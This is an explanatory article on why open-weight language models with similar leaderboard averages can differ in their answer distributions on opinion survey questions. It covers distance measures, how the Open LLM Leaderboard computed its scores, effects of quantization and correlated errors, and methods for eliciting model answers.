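# Reliability of open-source language models on subjective questions: why models with similar benchmark scores differ in answer distributions

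## Opinion questions, answer distributions and how they are compared

Open-weight language models are text-generating AI systems whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People often call them open-source, even when the developer keeps the training data and code private. Users often choose between them using leaderboards, which rank models by their average score on several benchmarks. Most benchmarks consist of keyed questions, which are multiple-choice questions with one answer marked correct. But people also ask these models subjective questions about opinions, values and preferences, which have no correct answer. Two models with nearly the same leaderboard average can answer subjective questions quite differently.

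Pollsters in several countries have asked people to choose which matters more, a good democracy or a strong economy. In an invented example, models A and B both average 70 on a leaderboard, but A puts 95% of its probability on democracy and 5% on the economy, while B puts 60% on democracy and 40% on the economy. If you ask each model once, you will probably get "democracy" both times. If you ask each a hundred times, with the software drawing each answer at random from the model's probabilities, A will pick the economy about five times and B about forty.

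Two models can both score 70 on a benchmark and still differ in their answer distributions, which the score doesn't show. A common scoring method gives a model full credit on a question with an answer key if it assigns the correct letter the highest probability, whether that is 60% or 95%, and opinion questions have no correct letter.

### What a language model outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To put a survey question to a model, researchers write out the question and its lettered options and stop where the next token should be a letter. Suppose the model gives 0.57 to "A", 0.03 to "B" and 0.40 to all other tokens together. Dropping the other tokens and dividing by the remaining 0.60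 gives model A's 95% and 5%. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, give a four-option example with shares of 70, 20, 8 and 2%. The probability on other tokens can be tiny. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), the option digits received more than 99% of the probability on average.

These rescaled probabilities are the first-token distribution, which is one form of answer distribution. An answer distribution is the share of probability, or of repeated answers, that a model gives to each option. Researchers can also generate many answers and count how often each option appears, or ask the model to state what percentage of a population would choose each option. These elicitation methods can produce different distributions for the same model, so a distribution is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

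Developers build these models in two stages. The first produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), shifting it toward answers that people or other models rated higher (preference training), and rewarding good results (reinforcement learning). Developers often release both versions under nearly the same name, and the two can answer opinion questions very differently.

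### Measuring spread and distance

Model A is more concentrated than model B, and normalized entropy puts a number on that. For $n$ options with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i ,$$

which runs from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (equal shares). Model A gets 0.29 and model B gets 0.97. Entropy ignores which option has the probability, so a model with 95% on the economy would also get 0.29.

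Real models show gaps of this kind. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the answers of three open-weight models with human answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The human answers had an average entropy of 0.766, while the models' first-token distributions had averages between 0.17 and 0.51. All three models therefore had narrower distributions than the public, and their averages also differed widely from one another.

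To compare two distributions $p$ and $q$ with each other, the simplest measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| .$$

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Between models A and B it is ½(0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35, so you would have to move 35% of the probability to turn one model's distribution into the other's.

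Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put the democracy question to a post-trained model from the AI company Anthropic. The model assigned a probability of 1.35% to "a strong economy", which 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose. The model's total variation distance was therefore at least 0.40 from the American public and at least 0.82 from the Russian public, based on that option alone.

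Many survey questions have more than two options, and the options usually run in order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all". Total variation distance is misleading for these questions because it ignores the order. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, give an extreme case in which every human answers "a great deal", one model always answers "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". Both models get a distance of 1, although "a fair amount" is closer to the human answer.

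They therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far the probability has to travel as well as how much of it. With the options numbered 1 to $N$, and $P_k$ and $Q_k$ standing for the total probability on options 1 to $k$, it is

$$W(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |P_k - Q_k| .$$

In the extreme case, this gives a distance of 1 step for "a fair amount" and 3 steps for "not at all". The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so Santurkar and colleagues define an alignment score as the average of $1 - W/(N-1)$ over all questions, where 1 is a perfect match.

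The table works through a less extreme case, again with invented numbers: a public and four models on a four-point scale.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Normalized entropy | Total variation from public | Wasserstein from public | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.92 | – | – | – |
| Model C | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
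| Model D | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Model E | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Model F | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.73 |

Models C and D each misplace ten percentage points of probability, C by one step and D by three. Only the Wasserstein distance reflects this difference. For model C, the distance is |0.4 − 0.3| + |0.7 − 0.7| + |0.9 − 0.9| = 0.1.

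The lower rows show that a model can score well on alignment with uninformative answers. Model F shows no diversity of opinion and still scores 0.73, because "a fair amount" is close to every respondent's answer. Model E spreads its probability evenly whatever the question and scores 0.83. Something similar seems to happen in practice. When Liu and colleagues asked one open-weight model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, to write out percentages, Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions for closeness to the model, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. They attribute this to Mongolian opinion being nearly uniform on these questions, though they don't rule out a real affinity. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human answers, accounts for this problem by dividing a model's total variation distance by the average distance between human answers and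 a uniform answer, which makes the uninformative guess the reference point.

A normalized distance is also easier to picture when converted to steps on the answer scale. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, prompted three open-weight models to answer as people of various countries, ages and education levels. Of all the pairings of model and country, the Chinese-built Qwen3-4B and the Chinese population had the largest normalized distance, 0.436. On a five-point scale, matching the two distributions would mean moving each unit of probability an average of 1.7 steps.

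All of this assumes that the options are in order. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports 9% more excited than concerned, 52% more concerned than excited, and 37% equally concerned and excited, with the "equally" option last. If those options are numbered 1, 2 and 3, moving from "more excited" to "equally" counts as twice as far as moving from "more excited" to "more concerned", even though "equally" belongs between them. In such cases, Santurkar and colleagues give the hedging option at the end the mean of the other numbers, here 1.5. They also leave refusals out of the distance and compare them separately.

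Durmus and colleagues instead use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options and compares each distribution with the average of the two. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Jensen-Shannon, Wasserstein and an equal mix of both. Scores from different measures cannot be compared directly.

### Polls as a yardstick for models

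Earlier studies gave language models political quizzes or contentious statements and recorded which side they took. Santurkar and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from opinion polls, for which experts had already chosen the topics and tested the wording. Each question came with answers from thousands of people, so the researchers could compare a model's answers with the whole spread of opinion and not just the majority view.

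Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, fielded between 2017 and 2021. Pew's *The American Trends Panel* describes a standing group of roughly 10,000 US adults, whom Pew selects at random and surveys online or by phone. Pew weights the answers, counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions, with the weighted answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups within it. Santurkar and colleagues edited questions that depended on earlier ones so that each could stand alone, then gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the first-token distributions.

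Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall US public than any of the nine models was. On most topics, the gap between model and public was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a post-trained model, typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option. Its alignment score with self-described moderates was 0.705, compared with 0.792 for the base model davinci and 0.822 for ada, another base model, which scored highest of the nine. Ada's score does not establish that it understood moderates best, because a fairly flat distribution can produce a similar score without any understanding, as model E shows.

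OpinionQA covers only the United States and only English. Durmus and colleagues released a global counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, with 2,556 questions, of which 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The World Values Survey has run in waves since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, reached 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to the European Values Study's *Joint EVS/WVS*. The eighth is planned for 2024 to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*.

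Polls are estimates too, and they are much less precise for small groups. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that the margin of sampling error in an August 2026 wave was 1.6 percentage points for all 5,166 respondents but 7.5 points for the 252 born in 2001 or later. A five-point gap between a model's answers and the poll result for this youngest group is within the margin of error, so it may not mean the model is wrong.

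Public opinion also changes over time. On the AI question above, the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the next summer, according to Pew Research Center. An unchanged model that matched the first poll would have been 14 points off the second. Researchers were still using OpinionQA in 2026, when its human answers were at least five years old.

### Three properties that go by the name of reliability

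Calling a model reliable on subjective questions could mean that it keeps its answer when the question is repeated or reworded (consistency), that its answer distribution matches that of a named population (distributional alignment), or that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies (calibration). A model can have any of these properties without the others.

It is easy to find models that answer consistently but differently from people. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had six models, two of them small open-weight Llama models, answer a survey for staff who monitor organizations' computer networks for attacks. They proposed ten runs per model to check stability. The models' answers were stable across runs but more uniform than the experts' and closer to the middle of the scale. The first experiment had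 only six human experts, too few to support strong conclusions about the profession, though the study also compared the models with published surveys of practitioners.

Matching the public's answer distribution can conflict with consistency, if consistency means giving the same answer twice. If a model draws its answers at random from a distribution $p$, two draws agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 0.905 for model A and 0.52 for model B. If the public splits 60/40 between democracy and the economy, model B matches it perfectly but gives a different answer on nearly half of all repeats. Two people chosen at random from that public would disagree just as often, but one person asked twice would usually give the same answer. How much consistency to expect therefore depends on whether the model stands in for a population or a single respondent.

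Simulations of single respondents can be judged against how consistently real people answer. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* correlates two independent answers from the same simulated person and divides the result by the correlation between real people's answers in two survey waves. A ratio of 0.9 or more counts as human-level, but the method for choosing among simulations penalizes ratios above 1 as well as below it, so it also penalizes simulated respondents whose answers never change.

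Consistency under rewording doesn't conflict with alignment in this way, since a model can give the same 60/40 split of answers to every phrasing. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested consistency across paraphrases, related questions, open-ended versions and translations, using 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They found models relatively consistent overall, but less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Santurkar and colleagues instead use "consistency" to mean whether a model sides with the same demographic group from topic to topic.

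Calibration is clearest on questions with known answers, where about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. A model could meet that standard and still answer 95/5 on an opinion question where the public splits 60/40, because opinion questions have no correct answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) include both consistency and calibration in their account of reliability for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as changing code. They treat both as independent of raw capability, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their account has no counterpart to distributional alignment, since an agent's success at a task doesn't depend on public opinion.

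Whether a model should match a population's answers depends on how it is used. A researcher who wants to try out a questionnaire before paying for a real survey needs the match. Someone asking a chatbot about euthanasia probably doesn't want an answer picked at random from American opinion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats matching a population as one of three goals; the others are presenting the whole range of reasonable answers and faithfully taking on a particular perspective when asked. Santurkar and colleagues point out that no single distribution can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and that matching some groups would mean reproducing racist views. They therefore offered OpinionQA as "a probe rather than a benchmark". *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which measures whether prompts move a model toward a given country's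 answers, likewise takes no position on whether that is desirable.

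## How a leaderboard average is built and what it leaves out

Leaderboards measure how often a model picks the answer that a question's author marked as correct, rather than these three properties. The best-documented example for open-weight models is the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran from 2023 to 2025 on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models for it. The leaderboard closed to new models on 13 March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026).

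Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why the company started its leaderboard. Hugging Face researchers had tried to reproduce published scores and found it nearly impossible, because developers gave no code and often chose the prompts that suited their own model best. The company therefore tested every model on the same questions, in the same order and with the same software. In June 2024 it switched to six harder benchmarks because models had caught up with humans on several of the old ones, some training sets contained benchmark questions, and some answer keys had errors.

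### From one question to the average

One question in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. It has four options, and A is correct. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.48 and the other three 0.22, 0.20 and 0.10. The scoring software picks the most probable option, A, and marks the answer correct. It scores every other question the same way, and the share of correct answers is the model's accuracy.

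A model that guesses at random would still get a quarter of these questions right. The second version of the leaderboard therefore rescaled each score so that guessing earned 0 and a perfect score earned 100. The leaderboard team gave the exact rule in a reply to a user, Ilyasch2, in *Raw results to normalized results*. With $s$ for the accuracy and $c$ for the accuracy expected from guessing, it is

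$$s' = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-c}{1-c}\right).$$

Rescaling turns an accuracy of 70% into 60 on a four-option test and 40 on a two-option test. Scores below chance become 0. If a benchmark has several subtasks, the software rescales each one and averages the results. The leaderboard average is the plain mean of the six benchmark scores.

The formula also explains a discrepancy in *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a forum post about Meta's base model Llama-2-7b. The user had rerun the MMLU-Pro benchmark and got 18.61 instead of the published 9.57 because they had not rescaled the score. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so $c$ is 0.1, and (0.1861 − 0.1)/0.9 is 0.0957. The table shows the model's published scores, with the number of options from Hugging Face's documentation.

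| Benchmark | What it tests | Options per question | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions, such as using a keyword | None (written answer) | 25.19 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning and language tasks | 2 to 19, depending on the task | 10.35 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems from school competitions | None (written answer) | 1.21 |
| GPQA | Biology, physics and chemistry at PhD level | 4 | 2.24 |
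| MuSR | Murder mysteries and other long puzzles | 2, 3 or 5, depending on the task | 3.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | Usually 10 | 9.57 |
| **Average** | | | **8.72** |

Rescaling can change which model ranks higher. In an example from Hugging Face, one model scores 0 on a hard test with written answers and 52 on a two-option test, while another scores 10 and 40. Their raw averages are 26 and 25. Under the formula, the 52 becomes 4 and the 40 becomes 0, so the second model leads with an average of 5 to the first model's 2. Rescaling in effect changes the tests' weights, because each raw percentage point above chance level is worth two points on a two-option test but one on a test with written answers.

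The correction for guessing is only approximate. It assumes a fixed number of options per question, so random guessing scores slightly above zero on tests where some questions have fewer. When recojt asked about one MuSR task in *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, the team answered that it assumed five options per question, although some questions have as few as two. A user raised the same problem with MMLU-Pro in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*.

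### The scoring software can change the ranking

In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on the leaderboard's MMLU test than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the code. Three widely used programs ran the same questions and scored them differently:

- The original program, from the team that made MMLU, compared the probabilities of the letters A to D and ignored all other tokens.
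- Stanford's program, HELM, had the model generate its answer. If the most probable next token was some unrelated word, the model got no credit.
- The program behind the leaderboard, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each a letter followed by its text.

LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original program, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's program. Falcon-40B, another open-weight model, scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7% in the same order. LLaMA led by about seven points under the first two programs and trailed by about four under the third. EleutherAI later changed its code to match the original.

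The mathematics benchmark had a similar problem. The leaderboard's software expected every answer to end with a fixed sentence, and marked many correct answers as wrong because the model had phrased them differently. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face wrote a better answer checker and regraded all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. The average model gained 61 correct answers out of 1,324. DeepSeek's models usually put their answers in a typeset box, which the old software could not read, so their scores almost tripled. Some models rose 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard. Two models with equal averages in January 2025 could therefore be far apart by March, even though neither had changed.

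### Composite scores in late 2026

Hugging Face's site now has a separate leaderboard for each benchmark, according to its *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*. The company no longer publishes an overall average. Other organizations still combine benchmarks into one number, and they rank open-weight and closed models together.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis was still using its Intelligence Index to rank new releases in November 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. There is no category for opinions or values. In the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's data from 2 November, the general category includes a factual-knowledge test that contributes 10% of the index for accuracy and 5% for not making up answers. By contrast, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that the old leaderboard's tests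 generally gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model lost nothing by guessing.

Ties and near-ties are common on such scales. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, as tied for first place among open-weight models with a score of 54. A rival index from the research group Epoch AI, which includes uncertainty ranges, puts the open-weight Kimi K2.7 Code at 150.07 (about 147 to 156) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 Pro at 150.48 (about 147 to 157). Scores from different dates are harder to compare because, as Raschka warns, a change in the Intelligence Index may come from a change in its tests and not from the models.

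### Confidence is lost when answers are marked

Because only the top option counts, a model that puts 51% on the right option gets the same score as one that puts 99% on it. If each spreads the rest evenly over three wrong options, their normalized entropies are 0.89 and 0.05. With four options, even 26% on the right one can earn full credit.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the probabilities of a model's two most probable options on MMLU. On questions the model got right, the gap averaged 0.715 for Llama-2-7b chat and 0.824 for Yi-34b chat. These averages cover different questions, since each model got different ones right, but they still show that models can choose right answers by very different margins.

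### One average can stand for many profiles

Averaging benchmark scores hides where a model is strong or weak. Nearly half of Llama-2-7b's points came from one benchmark, IFEval, and almost none came from mathematics. A model that scored 8.72 on all six benchmarks would have had the same average.

Post-training can greatly change a model's scores on individual benchmarks. When the second version of the leaderboard opened, Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked second with an average of 36.67, but it scored only 4.92 on the science benchmark GPQA, while its base model scored 19.67. Before rescaling, those scores correspond to about 29% and 40% of questions answered correctly. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's heavy post-training had damaged the model's expert knowledge. IFEval, by contrast, has a format that favors post-trained models. A base model and a post-trained model can therefore have the same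 average but different scores on individual benchmarks, and these two kinds of model often answer opinion questions very differently.

Models may also have equal averages partly because they are about the same size, which reveals little about their opinions. Kearns analyzed leaderboard results with a standard method from psychology that looks for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. The method found one dominant factor, which appeared to be little more than a stand-in for the number of parameters. Kearns' alternative statistical model, which accounts for size separately, fitted the data better.

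### How far two models with equal scores can disagree

Averaging over questions also discards which questions the model missed. Two models that each score 70% on 100 questions may have missed the same 30 questions or two entirely different sets of 30.

There is a limit to how much they can disagree. A keyed question has only one right answer, so two models can differ on it only if at least one of them is wrong. If the models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the share of questions that at least one of them misses cannot exceed the sum, and neither can the share $D$ on which they disagree:

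$$D \le e_1 + e_2 .$$

Two models that each score 70% can disagree on at most 30% + 30% = 60% of questions, which happens if they never miss the same question. If they make identical mistakes, they never disagree. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove the upper bound in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, crediting a similar result to Madani and colleagues (2004). They conclude that accuracy alone does not reveal how much two models disagree, so researchers have to measure disagreement separately.

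Even near-copies of a model can disagree often. Researchers trained the same image-recognition network several times on the same pictures, varying only random details such as the starting values and the order of the pictures. On one standard dataset, each network was about 91.7% accurate, but two of them typically disagreed on 8% of the pictures, about half the maximum of 16.7% possible at that accuracy. Language models from different companies differ in far more than these random details.

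Statisticians and computer scientists have studied the same problem in models that make decisions about people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models of nearly equal accuracy make conflicting predictions. In their smallest example, four simple classifiers each get 75 of 100 cases right, and each misses a different 25. Any two therefore disagree on 50 cases, the most possible at that accuracy.

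Marx and colleagues also studied COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend. They measured discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that could change if the best model were swapped for one that is almost as accurate, and ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one such model. When they allowed a loss of one percentage point in accuracy, discrepancy was over 17% and ambiguity was 44%. The prediction for many defendants therefore depended on an almost arbitrary choice between models. Choosing between two language models with the same leaderboard average is similar, except that no later outcome shows whether an answer to a subjective question was right.

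### Compressed models keep their score but change their answers

Some of the clearest evidence for language models comes from compression. Large models take up a lot of memory, so people who run open-weight models on their own computers often use quantized copies, which store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Developers usually defend these copies by showing that benchmark accuracy has barely changed.

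Dutta and colleagues compared quantized copies of models, mainly from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with the originals. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within two points of the original. But five of the six methods changed many individual answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% of them. This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise the number of changed answers on MMLU by 43%.

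The gains and losses roughly cancel out, even though there are more ways to lose a right answer than to gain one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the two most probable options. Compression adds small errors to the probabilities, and these change the answer mainly when the gap is narrow. The gap tends to be narrower when the model is wrong. For Llama-2-70b chat on MMLU, it averaged 0.434 on wrong answers and 0.758 on right ones. One 4-bit method accordingly changed 13.2% of that model's wrong answers but only 5.0% of its right ones. Typically, more than a third of the changed wrong answers became right, which was enough to roughly offset the losses.

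Dutta and colleagues also gave the models 80 short conversations and had GPT-4 grade the replies. Copies with many flipped answers did significantly worse than the originals, despite equal accuracy. Larger models flipped less, though Llama-2-70b still changed 3 to 8% of its answers under 4-bit compression. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The problem also comes up when users replace one model with another. *When the Model Retires* (2026), which looks at software whose developers must switch models because a provider is withdrawing one, cites evidence that a new model can do worse on individual questions without this showing in its overall score.

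This explanation doesn't depend on having an answer key, so compression should also change a model's answers to opinion questions wherever its top two options are close in probability. A model could easily switch answers if it splits 52/48 between two options, but would rarely do so if it puts 99% on one.

### Why the limit disappears on opinion questions

High accuracy limits how much models can disagree on questions with an answer key. Two models that each score 95% can differ on at most 10% of the questions, and two perfect models cannot differ at all. Opinion questions have no single answer that good models must give, so this reasoning does not apply to them.

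A leaderboard average doesn't limit how much two models can disagree on opinion questions. For any model, a second could give the same answer to every question with an answer key and the opposite answer to every two-option opinion question. Both would have the same average, whatever that score is. If each put all its probability on its answer, the total variation distance between them on the opinion questions would be 1, the maximum. Real models use the same parameters for both kinds of question, so their opinions may not vary this freely. Researchers can test for a connection by correlating benchmark scores with survey results, but the way the average is calculated doesn't guarantee one.

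You can get a bound back by comparing both models with the same human population. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If $h$ is the public's answer distribution, then

$$TV(p,q) \le TV(p,h) + TV(h,q) .$$

In the earlier table of invented distributions, models C and D are each 0.10 from the public, so they can be at most 0.20 apart. Their actual distance is 0.10. Calculating this bound requires survey answers to the same questions, which a leaderboard does not collect.

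### Different models often make the same mistakes

There is also substantial evidence that models are more alike than these worst cases suggest. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the individual answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both had missed.

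| | Open LLM Leaderboard | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Share of pairs above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

Chance agreement was lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard because most of its questions had ten options, compared with four on HELM. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, even though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

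More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and architectures. Their regression for HELM implies an agreement rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The pattern also appeared on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but was weaker. If it continues to hold as models improve, new models could become more alike, at least on keyed questions.

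To see what this does to the 60% limit, let $b$ be the share of questions that both models miss, and $a$ the rate at which they then pick the same wrong option. The disagreement is exactly

$$D = e_1 + e_2 - b(1+a) .$$

Suppose, for illustration, that two models each score 70% and miss the same 20% of questions. With the average HELM rate of 0.6 for $a$, they disagree on 28% of questions, less than half the limit. If they picked their wrong options at random, they would disagree on 33%. Most of the reduction in this example comes from missing the same questions rather than from choosing the same wrong answers.

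Some of the agreement may come from the tests. Test writers try to make wrong options tempting, so models may choose the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If two models both give the correct answer to a question with a faulty key, they count as sharing a mistake, and this would happen more often with more accurate models. Hugging Face gave errors in MMLU as a reason for replacing it, and HELM's questions come from MMLU.

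It is less clear whether this agreement extends to questions without an answer key. In their closest test of this, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations themselves, and acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. For each model, they took the difference between its rating and the human one. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies, and a higher one between models that were closer to the human ratings. This suggests that models also share tendencies in matters of judgment. But part of the correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusually harsh rating of one résumé would make every model look too generous on it. One model can also give consistently higher ratings than another even when the correlation between them is high.

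Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett on creative tasks, which have no correct answers either. Responses from different models resembled each other much more than responses from different people did. This makes it plausible that models share many opinions too, perhaps because their developers use similar data and methods. On the leaderboard questions, Kim and colleagues compared only the options that the models chose, not the probabilities behind them. Their method would count models A and B from the earlier example as agreeing because both choose democracy over the economy, even though one splits 95/5 and the other 60/40.

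## Four ways to obtain a model's answer distribution

Researchers can obtain a model's answer distribution in four ways: read the probabilities of the option letters, generate an answer many times and count the results, let the model reply in its own words and have a second model sort the replies, or ask the model for percentages. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation* that there is no standard practice. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for putting questionnaires to models, supports all four methods. The choice matters because the ranking of two models can reverse when the method changes.

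The table shows results for each of the four methods on the question about democracy and the economy. The results are invented and all for the same model.

| Method | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Question and lettered options | Read the probability of each letter as the next token and rescale | 95% democracy, 5% economy | The written reply starts with another word or picks another option |
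| Repeated sampling | Question and lettered options | Generate 100 replies and count the letters | 72 democracy, 18 economy, 10 refusals | Nearly all replies are the same |
| Free text with a judge | Question without options | Generate 100 replies; a second model assigns each to an option | 60 democracy, 15 economy, 25 unusable | The judge misreads replies, or they fit no option |
| Verbalized percentages | Question, options and usually a named population | Read the numbers from one reply | 55% democracy, 45% economy | The numbers don't match what the model itself would answer |

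### First-token probabilities

This method needs only one run of the model and has no sampling noise. In the earlier example, it kept the 0.57 on "A" (democracy) and the 0.03 on "B" (the economy) and discarded the 0.40 on all other tokens.

The discarded 0.40 belongs to other words that could begin a reply, such as "Sure" or "I". Rescaling assumes that these replies would split between the options just as the others do. Suppose instead that "Sure" has a probability of 0.30 and leads to each option half the time, while "I" has a probability of 0.10 and always begins a refusal. The model then answers "democracy" with a probability of 0.57 + 0.15 = 0.72 and "the economy" with 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18, and refuses with 0.10.

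The size of this error has a limit. Let $m$ be the total probability on the option letters, $p$ the first-token distribution, $r$ the distribution of outcomes among replies that start with another word, and $q$ the distribution over all replies, with refusals as an extra outcome. If the model sticks to any letter it starts with, then $q = mp + (1-m)r$, and therefore

$$TV(q,p) = (1-m)\,TV(r,p) \le 1-m .$$

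In the example, the distance is 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.23. When the option labels get more than 99% of the probability, as in the earlier survey simulations, discarding the remaining probability changes the result by less than one percentage point. A first-token distribution is therefore much easier to judge if the researchers also report $m$.

Some post-trained models rarely start their replies with an option letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six open-weight models 414 OpinionQA questions, ten times each with the options reordered. They compared the option whose letter was the most probable first token with the option given in the written reply. The two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7b chat and about 13% for the 70b version. Refusals explained much of the mismatch. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the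 six.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team, tested models on questions with an answer key. Llama 2 models always opened their replies with a space, and Google's Gemma-7b usually opened by repeating the word "Answer:". In such replies, the first-token method measures the probabilities of the option letters at a point where the model would hardly ever write one. Gemma-7b's first-token option and written answer differed on 56.8% of MMLU questions, and its accuracy was 30.2% by first token but 50.8% by written answer. For Mistral-7b, the mismatch was only 10.2% and the two accuracies were almost equal. Comparing the two models by first token would therefore have made Gemma look much weaker than it was.

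The problem persists in newer models. Ahnert and colleagues tested ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, and methods based on token probabilities still produced more invalid answers than the alternatives, especially with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. For reasoning models, Ahnert and colleagues used the probabilities of the first token after the working. Those probabilities depend on what the model wrote in that run, so getting the whole distribution would require averaging over many runs.

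Researchers can partly fix these problems by adding up the probabilities of different tokens that stand for the same option, or by inserting an opening such as "My answer is" so that the option comes next. They can also block every token that is not an option, which guarantees a valid answer but hides how often the model would have written something else. Some commercial services return only the 20 most probable tokens, so an unlikely option may be missing. Anyone running an open-weight model themselves can see the probabilities of all tokens.

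### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling poses the same question many times and lets the model finish its reply each time. Software draws each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ is drawn with probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, higher values flatten them, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

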